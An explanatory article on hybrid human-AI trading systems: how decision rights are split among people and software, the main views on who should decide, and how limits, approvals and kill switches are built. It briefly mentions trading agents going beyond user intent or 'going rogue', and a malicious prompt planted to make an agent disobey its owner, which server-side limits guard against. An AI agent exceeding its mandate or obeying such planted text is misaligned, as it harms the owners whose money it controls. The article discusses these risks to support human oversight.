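# Hybrid human-AI trading systems: how decisions are divided between people and software, and how the division is judged

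## Who decides what in a trade

In a hybrid human-AI trading system, software proposes and executes trades in shares, bonds, currencies or other assets, while people set its limits and rule on exceptions. An exception is a proposed trade or rule change that the system must send to a person for a decision before going ahead. Hybrids fall between human trading and full automation. In human trading, a person chooses each trade, though software may advise or carry out the order. In full automation, software chooses and executes every trade within fixed limits, and no person rules on individual trades.

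ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a non-binding guide from the European Union's securities regulator, says that professional trading without any computer algorithm is now unusual. Knowing that a firm uses algorithms is therefore not very informative. It is more useful to know who holds each decision right, meaning the authority to decide one step of trading, such as proposing, approving, executing, stopping or changing the rules.

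### One order, step by step

Suppose an investment firm buys $2 million of shares in a single company for one of its funds. The purchase begins with a mandate, the agreement between the firm and its clients on what the fund may own and how much risk it may take. The clients and the firm's directors set it. Even a private investor who lets an AI agent trade for them sets a small mandate first. When Robinhood (2026), an American retail broker, opened its platform to customers' own agents, it confined each one to a separate account, where it can access only the money the customer deposits.

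The strategy comes next. It is a method for finding trades within the mandate, such as buying shares in companies whose profit forecasts are rising and selling them when the forecasts start to fall. Portfolio managers and researchers usually write the strategy, but a machine-learning model can derive one from past prices, and Robinhood advertises agents that define one from the customer's goals. The signal is the strategy's output for one stock on one day. It can come from an analyst who has read the company's accounts or from a model that scored several thousand companies overnight.

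The next decision is the size of the trade, such as $2 million rather than $200,000. A portfolio manager may set it by judgement, or a formula may calculate it from the fund's cash, its other holdings and how much the stock's price tends to move. It is easy to overlook who sets the size, but a person who approves a stock and leaves the amount to software has decided fairly little about the trade.

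*The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) describes how a portfolio manager's decision becomes an order at a large institution. The manager enters the order into an order management system, which tracks positions and cash. The system checks the order against the firm's own rules and the regulator's, and can block it if it fails. It may also merge the order with other managers' orders for the same stock. The order then moves to an execution management system, where a trader decides how and when to send it to a broker.

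Few traders would buy $2 million of a stock all at once, because a large order tends to push the price up. Instead, they give the order to an execution algorithm, software that splits it into small orders and places them over time. Traders call the large order the parent and the small ones its children. Beason and Wahal obtained records of 2.3 million parent orders that 961 institutions sent to four such algorithms at one broker between 2012 and 2016. The average parent was worth $287,000 (the median was only $17,000), ran for 84 minutes and produced 126 child orders, of which 38 led to a trade. The institution could set a price limit and a maximum share of the market's volume, and it could cancel the parent order, but it could not control the individual child orders.

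Those small decisions cost money. On the larger parent orders, the average price was 9.04 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) worse than the market price at the start, or about $1,800 on a $2 million purchase. Beason and Wahal estimate that this cost rose by 10 to 23 percent when the share of child orders an algorithm priced aggressively was one standard deviation higher, which adds a few hundred dollars to this purchase. A 5 percent fall in the stock would cost the fund $100,000. On an ordinary day, then, a firm that gives up the child orders but still chooses the stock keeps the decision with more money at stake.

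While the algorithm runs, the trader can follow the parent order, its child orders and the completed purchases on a screen, and monitoring software can do the same for every order in the firm. The right to halt may belong to the trader, to a risk manager with a kill switch (a control that cancels open orders and prevents new ones), or to an automatic limit, which can be a soft block that the trader can dismiss or a hard block that the trader cannot. Unlike most rights in a trade, the right to halt can be held by several of them without conflict, because any one of them can stop the trade.

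Some weeks later, the firm reviews how the purchase turned out and may retrain the model or change a threshold. Whoever is allowed to change the model influences every later trade, including those nobody reviews individually.

The same order can thus be automatic at one step and human at the next, and market regulators already record trades that way. Under a rule of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, the report on a trade identifies the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. If several people made it together, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set beforehand. A separate FCA rule, *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for execution of a transaction*, does the same for the choice of trading venue and the other conditions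 of execution. One report can therefore show a human decision with machine execution, or the reverse. The two entries don't show who could have halted the trade or who last changed the model.

ESMA, by contrast, counts trading as algorithmic if a computer determines any one parameter of an order, such as whether to start it, its timing, price or quantity, or how to manage it afterwards. Software that only routes orders to a venue does not count. Trading is still algorithmic if a trader authorises each order before it goes out, because the computer has still determined the parameter. A manager who picks every stock by hand but leaves the buying to an execution algorithm is therefore trading algorithmically under ESMA's test, while also fitting the definition of human trading. Both descriptions are correct, so "automated" describes a single step better than a whole firm.

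### From advice to full automation

Two further forms fall between human trading and full automation. In the first, software ranks stocks or flags an opportunity, and a person decides whether to act and enters the order. Strictly, this is still human trading, and ESMA excludes such tools from its definition of algorithmic trading as long as the execution is not algorithmic either. In the second, software prepares a complete order, but a person must approve every trade.

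A hybrid system needs human approval only for trades that its designers define as exceptions. How much people decide depends on that definition, and can range from approving every trade, if all count as exceptions, to full automation, if none do.

Engineers had the same problem describing other machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control undersea vehicles remotely, and introduced a ten-level scale of automation that researchers still use. The table paraphrases the levels in their later, standard form and lists the trading arrangements beside them.

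| Level | What the computer does | Nearest arrangement in trading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Human trading without software |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Software that only advises |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Software that only advises |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Software that only advises |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | Approval for every trade; exceptions in a hybrid |
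| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Hybrid with a veto period before each trade |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | Ordinary trades in a hybrid; full automation with notices |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only on request | Full automation |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only if it decides to | Full automation |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people | None of these, since people still set the limits |

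A hybrid system does not fit a single level in the table. It may run at level 7 for 990 trades and at level 5 for ten others, which may be the important ones.

Products for private investors can differ in small but important ways. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* compares the terms of five firms that began offering trading agents in 2026. Coinbase Advisor needs the user's approval before any action, which is level 5. Robinhood's agents can trade without asking, and the customer gets a notice of each trade, which is level 7 (though Robinhood also promises a preview, "when appropriate", of trades that the customer asks for). At Public, the customer approves each agent before it goes live, which means approving a set of rules without seeing any particular trade. A separate product, Coinbase for Agents, lets the user cap the capital and the size of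 trades. This arrangement is a hybrid if orders above the cap go to the user to decide, but full automation within fixed limits if the system simply rejects them.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the scale. They split the work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each its own level. This suits trading much better. The firm with the $2 million order might gather and analyse data almost without human help, but rate level 4 for choosing the stock, because the manager decides on a model's suggestion, and level 7 for execution. The revised scale still leaves out the rights to set the mandate, call a halt and change the model later, since these lie outside the cycle of a single action. This gap matters for the study of hybrids because a person who holds those three rights has considerable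 power even over a system that rates 7 or higher on all four functions.

### Execution algorithms, rule-based strategies and trading agents

Trading algorithms differ widely in how much they decide. An execution algorithm receives an instruction, such as to buy $2 million of a stock, and decides only how to carry it out. Two common designs are the time-weighted schedule, which buys equal pieces over a fixed period, and the volume-weighted schedule, which buys more when the market is likely to be busy. Staff at the SEC (2014), the American securities regulator, warned against classifying such software as high-frequency trading, which depends on placing orders extremely fast.

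Execution software can be quite sophisticated without having the authority to choose which stock to trade. *Using AI to Develop Optimal Trade Execution Strategies* (CFA Institute, 2026) describes a model that three University of Exeter students trained by trial and error to speed up or slow down trading as market conditions changed. It beat a time-weighted schedule in about two thirds of simulations, by an average of about 20 basis points, or $4,000 on a $2 million order. The simulations involved one instrument, traded once a day, and live trading would add fees and delays. The students' contrast between their model and fixed schedules is also a little unfair to commercial products, which can react to events too. Beason and Wahal found that the algorithms in their data switched between patient and aggressive child orders depending on the results of previous ones.

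A rule-based strategy buys when stated conditions hold and sells when they no longer do, and it may also set the size of the trade. ESMA distinguishes an algorithm, a set of computerised instructions that determines at least one parameter of an order, from a strategy, the decision logic that pursues a trading objective through one or more algorithms. SoFi's Composer, another product in Finder's comparison, follows rules that the customer sets in advance and can test on historical data. The person who wrote the rules has in a sense made the trading decisions beforehand, and can work out what the software will do with a given set of prices.

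That is much harder with a trading agent, a language-model system that reads information, chooses trades and can place orders. Its instructions may be a few sentences of ordinary English. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that an agent connected to Robinhood can read the account's balances, positions and order history, and can buy and sell stocks on its own. It also cites a warning from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, that agents may go beyond what the user intended and make decisions that are hard to follow.

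Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, puts the three kinds of software into a history in which firms automated first rules, then predictions, and now whole workflows. The stages overlap, and one system can contain all of them. An agent may pick the stock, a fixed formula may set the amount, and an execution algorithm may do the buying. Gong also separates what an agent proposes from what reaches the market, and writes the relation as

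$$q = \Lambda(D; A, S)$$

Here $D$ is the proposed trade, $q$ is the trade executed, and $\Lambda$ stands for the approvals, limits and checks in between. $A$, which Gong calls autonomy depth, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the agent can act without human approval. $S$ measures how well people can reconstruct the agent's decisions and intervene. Two firms with identical agents can therefore trade differently. The formula is theoretical, and Gong does not calibrate it to any market. $A$ also has the same weakness as a single level on the older scale, because a firm where people pick the stocks and software executes the trades has no obvious value of $A$.

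### How much time a person has

Some trading decisions happen too fast for a person to make. High-frequency traders place orders within "tiny fractions of a second", according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014). The fastest machines respond to a price change in microseconds, or millionths of a second, while a person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to a light. People can set the rules and limits beforehand, stop the whole system while it is trading, and study the results afterwards, but they cannot judge each order as it is placed.

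Ordinary execution is slower, though not always by much. Beason and Wahal found that aggressively priced limit orders took a median of 0.12 seconds to complete, excluding those that expire at once if they find no match. But the average parent order is split into 126 child orders over 84 minutes, or about one every 40 seconds, so a trader could in principle approve each one. With a hundred parent orders running at once, the trader would face two or three requests a second, which could be too many for one person to handle even if each decision alone were manageable.

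Approving the parent order is more practical. The cost of waiting depends on how long the signal stays good. Gong notes that a market data feed may update thousands of times a second, whereas accounting figures may change once a quarter. If the case for the $2 million purchase rests on quarterly accounts, an investment committee can take two days to decide and probably lose little. If it rests on a news item that other traders are reading at the same moment, a half-hour delay may eliminate the whole profit.

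Who decides also depends on whether the person is available. Robinhood warns customers that agents' strategies can move quickly and "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time", even though the customer can disconnect an agent with one tap. A customer who is asleep or at work may not see the notice for hours. Decisions about mandates, retraining and rule changes are made over weeks or longer, so time pressure is no reason to leave them to software.

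## Three views on who should make the decision

Child orders are placed too quickly for a person to approve each one, but either a person or the software could choose the stock, set the size of the purchase or reject a trade that looks wrong. People in the industry hold three main views on who should. Some would leave every trade to the software, others would leave every trade to a person, and a third group would let the software trade within limits and send only the exceptions to a person.

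Hardly anyone wants software to write its own mandate or a trader to place 126 child orders by hand. The disagreement is mostly about the steps in between, especially whether a person should be able to veto a trade that the software has chosen.

### Software should decide every trade

The oldest argument for this view comes from psychology. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about forecasts such as whether a patient will recover or a released prisoner will offend again. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared the forecasts of experts who had studied a case with those of a formula that used a few facts about it. In nearly all of the studies, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

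Grove and Meehl returned to the question in 1996. They define the formal method as one that uses an equation, graph or actuarial table to reach a probability or expected value, and the informal method as one in which a person reaches a conclusion "in the head". The earliest comparison they know of dates from 1943, when Theodore Sarbin tested forecasts of college students' first-year grades. The formula used two numbers, the student's high school record and an aptitude test score. The counsellors had these plus personality tests, a long questionnaire and an interview with each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less well. Grove and Meehl collected 136 such comparisons and found the experts clearly more accurate in only eight.

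One possible reason that people with more information predict worse is that they use it inconsistently. Alpha Architect (2013), a firm that manages money by quantitative rules, says that an analyst in a bad mood may draw a different conclusion from the same accounts, while a computer gives the same output for the same inputs. It also says that experts become overconfident and rely on rules of thumb that make good stories but have weak evidence behind them. The firm has a commercial interest in this argument, but psychologists had already found much the same. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted simple formulas to the past judgements of individual clinicians, and the formula was usually more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It had no extra information, but it applied the clinician's own method consistently.

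Greenbackd's *dreaming of electric sheep* (2010), a post on an investing blog, applies this literature to quantitative funds. It reports that decision makers who see a model's prediction and override it tend to do worse than the model. This matters more for hybrids than Meehl's original claim that experts do worse than formulas, because it suggests that a firm can't solve the problem by showing experts the formula's answer and letting them improve on it. The post attributes the worse results to overconfidence, since most people think restraints are useful for others rather than themselves. The investment strategist James Montier, whose 2006 report Greenbackd cites, described a model's performance as a ceiling from which people subtract, though they imagine it to be a floor on which they can build.

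Quantitative managers have turned this into a working rule. Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, in *Humans in charge of trading robots*, open with a line from the trader E. P. Chan, who has found that "it is seldom a good idea to manually override a model", however treacherous the market looks. They explain the appeal of such a rule with an idea from experimental game theory, the strategy method, in which players must write down in advance what they will do in every situation. Someone who has to commit beforehand thinks harder about what might happen, and can't be swept along by events. The price is that a trader who has chosen the wrong algorithm may be unable to stop it in time, or to learn from the market while trading. (Their own experiment did not bear out the hope that access to robots would keep prices closer to fundamental value.)

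Jim Simons, the mathematician who founded the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, gave a different reason in his public lectures. A firm can test a model on twenty years of past prices, but it can't test what the boss would have decided on each of those days. Once people override the model, the fund is no longer running the strategy its researchers tested, and its results are weaker evidence of whether the model works. This seems to me the best argument for the rule, because it holds even if some overrides turn out well.

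Software's speed is also an advantage when a signal goes stale quickly. Giving a person a veto is then costly even if they never use it, because the trade has to wait while they consider it.

Some firms now sell full automation as a product. The Daily Upside's *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager* reports that Ai Funds launched an exchange-traded fund in the summer of 2026 that its agent, BAILA, manages autonomously. The company's chief executive, Tal Schwartz, says the AI "isn't helping a portfolio manager make decisions. It makes them." Schwartz says that in most of what the industry calls AI-powered investing, the software suggests and a person decides, but expects AI-managed funds to become as ordinary as index funds. The fund is only a few months old, which is too new to show whether Schwartz's confidence is justified.

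Some supporters of the rule against overrides allow exceptions. In *Efficient Automated Trading System Overrides*, on the blog of QuantInsti, a company that teaches algorithmic trading, a practitioner allows changes to the settings before the trading day, or a temporary shutdown, when there is a rare risk, such as an earnings release by a company in the portfolio or an imminent interest rate decision. The practitioner suggests doing this no more than four to six times a year. A stricter supporter could reply that earnings releases and central bank meetings are scheduled, so a programmer can write them into the strategy and nobody needs to intervene.

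### People should decide every trade

Meehl supplied the best-known objection to his own argument. Suppose a formula based on a professor's age, habits and so on gives a 90 percent probability that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. If we then learn that the professor broke a leg this morning, it would be unreasonable to keep that estimate. The formula may be excellent on average, but it doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data used to build it.

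Suppose a trading strategy buys shares in companies whose profit forecasts are rising, and it picks one whose chief executive the police arrested an hour ago. Analysts haven't revised their forecasts yet, so the signal still looks good. A portfolio manager who has seen the news doesn't have to be a better forecaster than the model in general to reject the purchase, because the manager knows a decisive fact that the model lacks.

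Meehl himself stressed a limit to the broken-leg argument. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that experts who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. A broken leg is easy to verify, and it would obviously affect a trip to the cinema. A feeling that the market is nervous can seem just as compelling to the person who has it, even though it is hard to verify and its effect is unclear. Whether the argument justifies human control therefore depends on how often facts like the broken leg turn up, and on whether people can tell them from ordinary bad feelings.

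Defenders of human judgement often argue that AI's limits go beyond missing a single fact. Don Cody, who founded Global Macro Asset Management, told the Daily Upside that AI can create a hundred strategies in a day but can't identify which one will survive a market change that nobody has seen before. Cody uses AI for research and stress tests, and says it changes the hours spent on research, "not investment judgment". The investors described in S&P Global's *AI Enters the Investment Workflow* divide the work the same way. They use AI mostly to summarise research and find documents, and they see people as essential for understanding context and questioning assumptions.

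Language models add another reason for caution. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary by Sury, a finance professor at the University of Texas at Austin, argues that many impressive tests of trading agents are worthless because the model's training data already included what happened. One group of Sury's students built a strategy that predicted the 2023 rise of the chipmaker Nvidia almost perfectly, but its performance collapsed when they tested it on dates after the training data ended. This weakens one of the main reasons believers in full automation favor software, that they can test it on the past. Sury also worries that dozens of funds will build their signals on the same two or three models, feed them the same news and end up holding the same positions. Human inconsistency, which Meehl considers a fault, makes it less likely that everyone will sell at once.

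St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that traders at investment firms expect to keep their jobs for a while, because agents may go rogue and because human relationships have value. Relationships can matter when selling bonds, because many bonds don't trade every day and a fund that wants to sell a large block has to find a dealer willing to take it. A trader who knows the dealers can learn who might be interested without announcing the sale to the whole market, and may get a better price in a bad week from a dealer who expects to do business again.

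Executives in the bond market see a similar future, though they expect more automation. In Gestión's *La IA avanza en el mercado de bonos*, Michael Roberts of the bank HSBC says that AI agents could be trading bonds at Wall Street banks within a couple of years, but that experienced traders will have to stay involved to keep them under control. Izzy Conlin of Tradeweb, an electronic marketplace for bonds, doesn't yet see a world without human traders, and warns that trying to change ten-year-old habits quickly doesn't work. Bond-trading bots performed poorly in past periods of turmoil, according to the same article. Even in share trading, human floor traders at the New York Stock Exchange tended to do better than all-electronic trading, according to a study reported by the Miami Herald. The researchers could compare the two because the exchange closed its floor during the pandemic.

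The last part of the case concerns accountability. *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), a blog article from CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, describes how firms have traditionally organised it. Portfolio managers propose trades, risk teams challenge them, committees approve allocations, and compliance staff review what happened. For any important trade, a client can ask who approved it, why, and on what assumptions. A person who has to answer those questions has a reason to check the trade carefully before approving it. Software faces no professional consequences for a bad trade, so a firm that removes the human approver needs another way to make sure trades are checked carefully.

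### What three hedge funds reportedly do

Sury cites three large hedge fund managers as examples of firms that use AI well because they keep people in charge. At Bridgewater, by Sury's account, a portfolio manager must sign off on any suggested trade in a dashboard. At D. E. Shaw, trading desks can build their own tools, but a central team makes them log their prompts and follow rules on the use of models. Man Group's AlphaGPT system drafts the reasoning for trades and flags data anomalies before they reach the signals used in live trading.

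Only the first of these is human approval of trades. D. E. Shaw's central team controls how employees use language models, which is a different decision right that a firm could also exercise over a fully automated strategy. AlphaGPT works at an even earlier stage. The CFA Institute article describes it as generating, coding and testing trading ideas autonomously. Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research*, which draws on Man Group's own description, explains that one part of the system proposes hypotheses, another writes the code, and a third checks the results for statistical significance, risk and economic sense. Man Group calls it a "digital three-person research team". These accounts don't describe AlphaGPT placing orders, but they also don't establish that a person approves each trade based on its ideas. Software may well handle the remaining steps once a signal is in a quantitative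 fund.

A single firm can also hold more than one view. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Bridgewater had started a fund of about $2 billion that relies mainly on machine learning for its decisions. A statement such as "Bridgewater requires human sign-off" may therefore be true of only some of the firm's systems.

Surveys have the same problem. The Daily Upside cites a February 2026 survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 55 percent of asset managers said AI was part of the investment process for at least one strategy, and 91 percent planned to use more of it within a year. A firm that summarises company reports with AI and a firm that lets an agent run a fund could both be among the 55 percent.

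### Software should trade within limits, and people should rule on exceptions

The CFA Institute article accepts the need for accountability but questions whether approving trades can still provide it. Its example is a portfolio that rebalances at 3:07 a.m., when prices have begun to swing more widely and no manager is awake. The software acts within constraints that people approved earlier. The article argues that the decision that matters has therefore shifted from the trade to the design of the system, including its limits, thresholds and rules on when to send something to a person.

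If that is right, many jobs in the firm have to change. Investment committees decide where to allow autonomy and what evidence they need before extending it. Risk managers spend less time reviewing the portfolio manager's past decisions and more time anticipating what the system may do. The article recommends that firms approve risk limits through the same channels as investment policy, and that they separate the people who may change an agent's logic from those responsible for execution. It also recommends that committees look at patterns over time, such as how often an agent operates close to its limits and where people have overridden it.

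A strong argument for this approach is that some dangers don't show up in any single trade. The article describes a hypothetical portfolio that gradually becomes too concentrated even though every purchase is within the limits. A person approving the purchases one at a time could easily approve them all, while someone reviewing the whole portfolio each month would be more likely to notice the problem.

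The article also describes the main danger in its own proposal, governance drift. This happens when a firm widens a limit to reduce overrides and never tightens it again, or extends a system to new uses because it seems to work. After enough of these steps, the software has far more authority than anyone intended. The system can still be called "hybrid" at that point, because a firm can keep the same committees and dashboards while narrowing the definition of an exception until almost nothing qualifies.

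Regulators have practical reasons to lean the same way. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a speech that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, 2026). She was speaking about agents in payments as well as trading, and was not recommending that people withdraw. The Bank's interest in kill switches suggests that it expects people to keep the right to halt the agents.

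Gong calls a similar arrangement "bounded autonomy". Gong thinks the most plausible near-term outcome is that AI agents will work as supervised co-pilots, monitoring systems and constrained execution modules inside human decision processes. This is a forecast of what firms will do, so it doesn't prove that they will be right to do it. It is also broad, since a co-pilot that only suggests trades would suit most people who want humans to decide, while an execution module with its own limits is closer to a hybrid.

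The most detailed proposal for trading comes from Lei (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Statistical Arbitrage*. Statistical arbitrage is a family of strategies that bet on the relation between prices. If the shares of two oil companies usually move together and one falls behind, the software buys the laggard and sells the other short (that is, sells borrowed shares), hoping that the gap will close. In the simplest version the gap, or spread, is $s_t = p_{1,t} - \beta p_{2,t}$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two prices and $\beta$ is the usual ratio between them. The strategy assumes that the spread, measured from its normal level, behaves like this:

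$$ds_t = -\kappa s_t\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t$$

The last term is random noise of size $\sigma$. The first term pulls the spread back towards normal at a positive speed $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 0.1 per day, half of any gap should disappear in about seven days.

Now suppose the laggard has just lost its main drilling licence. The gap no longer has any reason to close, so in effect $\kappa$ has fallen to zero. But the software detects a wider gap than usual and may rate it as a better opportunity, in which case it buys more as the price falls. This is the most expensive kind of broken-leg case, because the missing fact makes the trade look more attractive just when it has stopped making sense.

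Lei would let machine learning generate the signals and guide execution, and give people four tasks. They set hard limits on positions and losses, and adjust these limits regularly. They review high-risk signals in which the model has high confidence, such as the oil trade. They take over when an emergency stop detects a crisis, and from time to time they check whether the model's signals make economic sense. The system then adds their corrections to the training data for the next version of the model.

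Lei notes that this last step helps only if the corrections rest on sound judgement. A nervous reviewer who vetoes good trades will train the model to avoid them, and the firm may no longer be able to tell whether a mistake came from the reviewer or the model. Lei presents the framework as a synthesis of earlier research and did not test it in a real or simulated market. Its claim to greater resilience is therefore untested, though it is a reasonable argument about where people ought to be useful.

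CFA Institute's *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026) supports having people review unusual trades because AI systems are least reliable when markets are under the most stress. A person who reviews only these trades can also give each one more time than a person who approves everything. In an example from the control of rogue traders, the technology publisher O'Reilly suggests that a firm could require human approval before an agent places more than ten orders an hour. Some customers may also refuse to use even an excellent algorithm, and so earn nothing from it, unless they keep the right to step in.

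### Why a right to decide may not mean much

All three views are about who should decide, but giving someone the authority may not be enough, for reasons that two economic models explain.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the actual control over decisions. Its model has a superior and a subordinate, who could be a portfolio manager and an analyst. There are several possible projects, some so bad that nobody would pick one at random. The manager has probability $E$ of learning which project is best, and the analyst has probability $e$. Each can raise this probability by working harder, but both dislike the extra effort.

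Suppose that the manager has formal authority. A manager who has done the work picks the project that suits the manager best. A manager who hasn't, but whose analyst has, does best to accept the analyst's proposal, as long as their interests are reasonably close. If neither knows anything, they do nothing. The manager's expected payoff is

$$u = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E)$$

Here $B$ is the manager's gain from the manager's favourite project, $\alpha$ is the fraction of that gain the analyst's favourite would bring, and $g(E)$ is the cost of the manager's effort. The manager approves every project but may in practice decide very few. For example, if the manager is informed 10 percent of the time and the analyst 80 percent, the manager's choice prevails in 10 percent of cases, the analyst's prevails in 72 percent, and nothing happens in the other 18 percent.

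The model also explains why a manager might give up the formal right to decide. An analyst whose boss may overrule the proposal has less reason to work on it. The analyst's benefit from a little more effort is proportional to $(1-E)b$ when the manager holds the right and to $(1-\beta E)b$ when the analyst does, where $b$ is the analyst's gain from their own favourite project and $\beta$ is the fraction of $b$ they still get from the manager's favourite. If $E$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.6, the two values are $0.5b$ and $0.7b$, so delegation makes extra effort 40 percent more rewarding for the analyst, but the manager loses some control.

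This account applies only partly to software. A trading model can easily hold real authority, since a busy person will tend to accept its proposals. But unlike the person, it doesn't need encouragement to work hard.

Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans take up that problem in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In their model, an organisation gives the decision either to an AI, whose choices match the organisation's aims more closely, or to a person, who has to make an effort to learn what each choice would bring. A very reliable AI gives the person less reason to make that effort. An organisation that needs the effort is therefore more likely to give the person authority, and it may invest less in making the AI reliable or accept a biased AI.

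A simpler calculation than theirs shows how a better AI could lead to worse decisions. Suppose the AI finds the right decision with probability $p$, and a reviewer corrects its errors with probability $e$. The reviewer gains 1 from each correction, but the effort reduces the reviewer's payoff by $e^2/2$. The expected payoff is $(1-p)e - e^2/2$, which is highest when $e = 1-p$. The final decision is then right with probability $p + (1-p)^2$.

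| AI is right | Reviewer catches its errors | Final decision is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 80% of the time | 84% of the time |
| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | 75% of the time |
| 90% of the time | 10% of the time | 91% of the time |

Raising the software's accuracy from 20 to 50 percent makes the result worse. The software gets 30 more decisions in every hundred right, but the reviewer corrects 25 errors instead of 64, because there are fewer to find and the reviewer looks less hard for them. Raising accuracy to 90 percent improves the result, although the reviewer then does almost nothing. The numbers depend on the assumed burden of effort, and a firm could change them by rewarding reviewers for the errors they catch.

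Supporters of full automation can point to the bottom row and question whether a reviewer is needed. Supporters of human trading can answer that someone with real responsibility for the decision would not have relaxed. In a hybrid system, how carefully people review trades depends partly on which ones they are sent. If a firm sends them every trade above a certain size, and the software is right on about 99 percent of those trades, they will have little reason to read carefully. If it sends them the trades on which the software is weakest, as Lei's framework is designed to do, $p$ is low for those trades and careful review is worth the effort. This requires the firm to know where its software is weak, which may be the hardest part.

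### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to facts that researchers can investigate, although a firm may earn more under one arrangement and still be safer under another. Six questions matter most:

1. Do funds that mix people and software earn more, after costs, than funds that rely on one or the other? Each camp expects its own arrangement to come out ahead, and the answer could differ between shares and rarely traded bonds.
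2. How often do people know something decisive that the software doesn't? Believers in full automation accept that broken legs exist, but think them too rare to justify a standing right of veto. The answer may also change as language models learn to read the news that older formulas ignored.
3. Can people recognise those occasions? A trader who steps in for every real emergency and for twenty false alarms may cost a fund more than one who never steps in. Chan's rule assumes that most interventions are false alarms, whereas a hybrid works only if people, or the rules that alert them, can usually tell the difference.
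4. Do people who must approve trades actually examine them? If approval becomes a habit, human trading and hybrids both lose much of their claim to safety, and the person's signature mainly shows whom to blame.
5. When a system fails, can anyone stop it before it has done most of the damage? Even a strong supporter of automation might want a kill switch if people can use it in time. If they can't, the limits have to work without them.
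6. Can a firm control who changes the limits and the model, and say afterwards who was responsible? Supporters of hybrids rely on this more than anyone, because they have moved the important decisions from the trade to the design of the system.

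## How limits, approvals and stops are built

In a hybrid system, people exercise much of their control over a trade through settings chosen weeks earlier. When the software proposes an order, a separate program checks it against those settings, then sends it to the market, rejects it or holds it for a person to review. Suppose the fund that was buying $2 million of shares has $100 million in total. The thresholds below are examples, since sensible ones depend on how a fund normally trades.

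### Limits on orders, positions and losses

The simplest limit is on the value of one order, which is the number of shares times the price. A fund whose largest ordinary order is $2 million might set this limit at $3 million. That will stop an order with an extra zero, but not a faulty program that sends the same $1 million order thirty times, because each order passes the check.

A position limit caps how much of any one company a fund may hold. Suppose the limit is $3 million, and the fund owns $1 million of a stock and has an open order for another $1.5 million. If the software now proposes buying $1 million more, the program that checks the limit should reject the order, because the fund would own $3.5 million if both orders were filled. A program that counted only completed purchases would calculate $2 million and allow the order. This mistake is easy to make because software can send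 several orders before the first one trades.

Position limits may matter more with language models than with older strategies. The Hindustan Times, carrying a Wall Street Journal report, describes a working paper in which researchers asked AI models for a general investment strategy. The models recommended concentrated portfolios, with highly valued stocks and the companies the media mentioned most often.

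A price limit rejects an order to buy at more than, say, 5 percent above the last market price. It catches misplaced decimal points. The market price should come from a different data feed than the strategy uses, or one bad number will corrupt both the order and the check.

A limit on the number of orders catches software stuck in a loop, but it has to be high enough to allow normal trading. A hundred parent orders like the average one in Beason and Wahal's study, running at once, would produce about 150 child orders a minute. A limit of 500 a minute would allow this, but after five seconds it would stop a program sending 100 orders a second.

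Loss limits are imprecise because they take effect only after losses have occurred. A fund may stop trading after it loses $500,000 in a day, but if a $2 million holding opens 30 percent lower after overnight news, the fund has lost $600,000 before it can sell a share.

All of these checks should run outside the software they restrict. Bitpanda's *MCP Server*, the Austrian broker's guide to connecting an AI assistant, describes a simple version. A customer can set one daily limit on purchases and another on sales for each API key, the credential that gives an agent access to the account. Bitpanda's server enforces the limits, so they hold even if the agent malfunctions or reads a malicious prompt, which is text planted to make it disobey its owner. Nobody can change or remove the limits on a key once they are set. The agent itself can call the tool that sets them, so a limit it could later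 raise would offer little protection. A daily limit only slows a mistake down, since an agent limited to €100 a day can still put €3,000 into a bad idea in a month.

### Blocks and exceptions

A firm can set two thresholds for the same quantity. For example, an order above $1 million might trigger a soft block, and one above $3 million a hard block. The trader can override the soft block to make an unusual but deliberate trade without asking anyone to change the limits. But traders can also dismiss soft blocks too easily. In 2022, a trader at Citigroup dismissed a pop-up that listed hundreds of warnings.

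Soft blocks are designed for orders placed by a person. When an agent places the order, the warning goes to the software whose judgement is in doubt. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a help page for customers who connect outside agents, lists one tool that simulates an order and returns any warnings, and another that places the order. A good agent may well act on the warnings, but that depends on the model and the customer's instructions. In a hybrid, an order that crosses the lower threshold should become an exception.

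Besides large orders, a firm might hold any order in a company that reports earnings that day, any order for which two data feeds disagree, and any trade that the model rates far more highly than usual. The last rule would catch the trade in the oil company that had lost its drilling licence.

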